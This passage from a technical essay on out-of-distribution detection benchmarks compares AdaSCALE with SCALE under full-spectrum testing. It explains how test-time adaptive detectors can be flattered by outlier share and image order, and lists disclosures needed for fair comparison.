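Another change to the test also shrank a gain, but only as measured by FPR95. *AdaSCALE* (2025) introduces a successor to SCALE and compares the two on networks trained with an extra step from the SCALE paper. With a ResNet-50, it reports that the successor reduced FPR95 by 12.6% on near outliers and 20.5% on far ones. (These must be percentages of SCALE's FPR95, since that was only 20.8% on far outliers.) In the "full-spectrum" version of the test, which also counts altered photographs of known classes as in-distribution,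 the reductions fell to 4.1% and 9.7%. The gains in AUROC hardly changed.

There is still no direct evidence that gains shrink because a test set is new. Getting it would require running detectors published before the new set existed on the same networks, with old and new outliers of similar difficulty, and comparing their leads over the baseline. Bitterwolf and colleagues credit *ViM* (2022) with having already described overfitting to a few test sets as a form of "hackability". *ViM* introduced a detector together with a new outlier set, OpenImage-O, which OpenOOD later adopted for both tuning and testing. NINCO was also soon reused, as a test set in the SCALE paper later in 2023.

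### Detectors that adapt to the test stream

Some detectors keep changing while they are in use, which is called test-time adaptation. Let $\theta_{t-1}$ be the detector's state after $t-1$ images. For the next image $x_t$, it computes a score and then updates itself:

$$s_t = S(x_t;\theta_{t-1}), \qquad \theta_t = U(\theta_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The update $U$ might move the threshold, store the image's features for later comparison or retrain part of the network. It uses test outliers but no labels. A stricter definition of "online" requires the detector to output $s_t$ before learning from $x_t$. Other versions process the whole test set before scoring any of it, which works only if the scores aren't needed immediately.

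How well this works depends on the share of outliers in the stream. Suppose a detector treats the lowest-scoring 100 of every 1,000 images as outliers and retrains on them. In a benchmark where half the images are outliers showing house numbers, nearly all of those 100 may well be house numbers. In a deployment with ten outliers per 1,000 images, at least 90 of the 100 are ordinary photographs, so the detector learns to reject images it should accept.

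The order of the images can also reveal which ones are outliers. Evaluation code often runs all the CIFAR-10 images first and then all the SVHN images. A detector that uses the average features of each batch then receives batches containing only house numbers, which are much easier to recognise than a single house number among photographs.

Adaptation is legitimate when the operator will receive such a stream in practice, is allowed to store and learn from it, and can tolerate mistakes on the first outliers of a new type. A wildlife camera whose pictures are sorted overnight meets these conditions. Adaptation is not suitable for a system that has to stop at the first unfamiliar object, or for one where an attacker can submit images to shift the detector.

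For a fair comparison, a paper on an adaptive detector should disclose:

- the share of outliers in the stream, their order and the batch size
- whether the detector scores each image before or after learning from it
- whether it starts afresh for each outlier set
- whether it ever receives labels saying which images are outliers
- which data the designers used to choose the settings of the update, such as its learning rate

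A detector that starts afresh on each outlier set adapts to each one separately, much like ODIN's separate searches. An operator could get the same benefit only if outliers of one type arrived in long runs. The choice of update settings also matters, because a team could tune the learning rate on the same stream used to compute the score, which would bring back oracle tuning.

The paper should also report results for the same detector with its updates switched off, and let rival detectors use the unlabelled stream where they can, for example to reset their thresholds. If it reported results on the first few hundred images of each new outlier type separately, an operator could see how many outliers the detector misses before it adapts.
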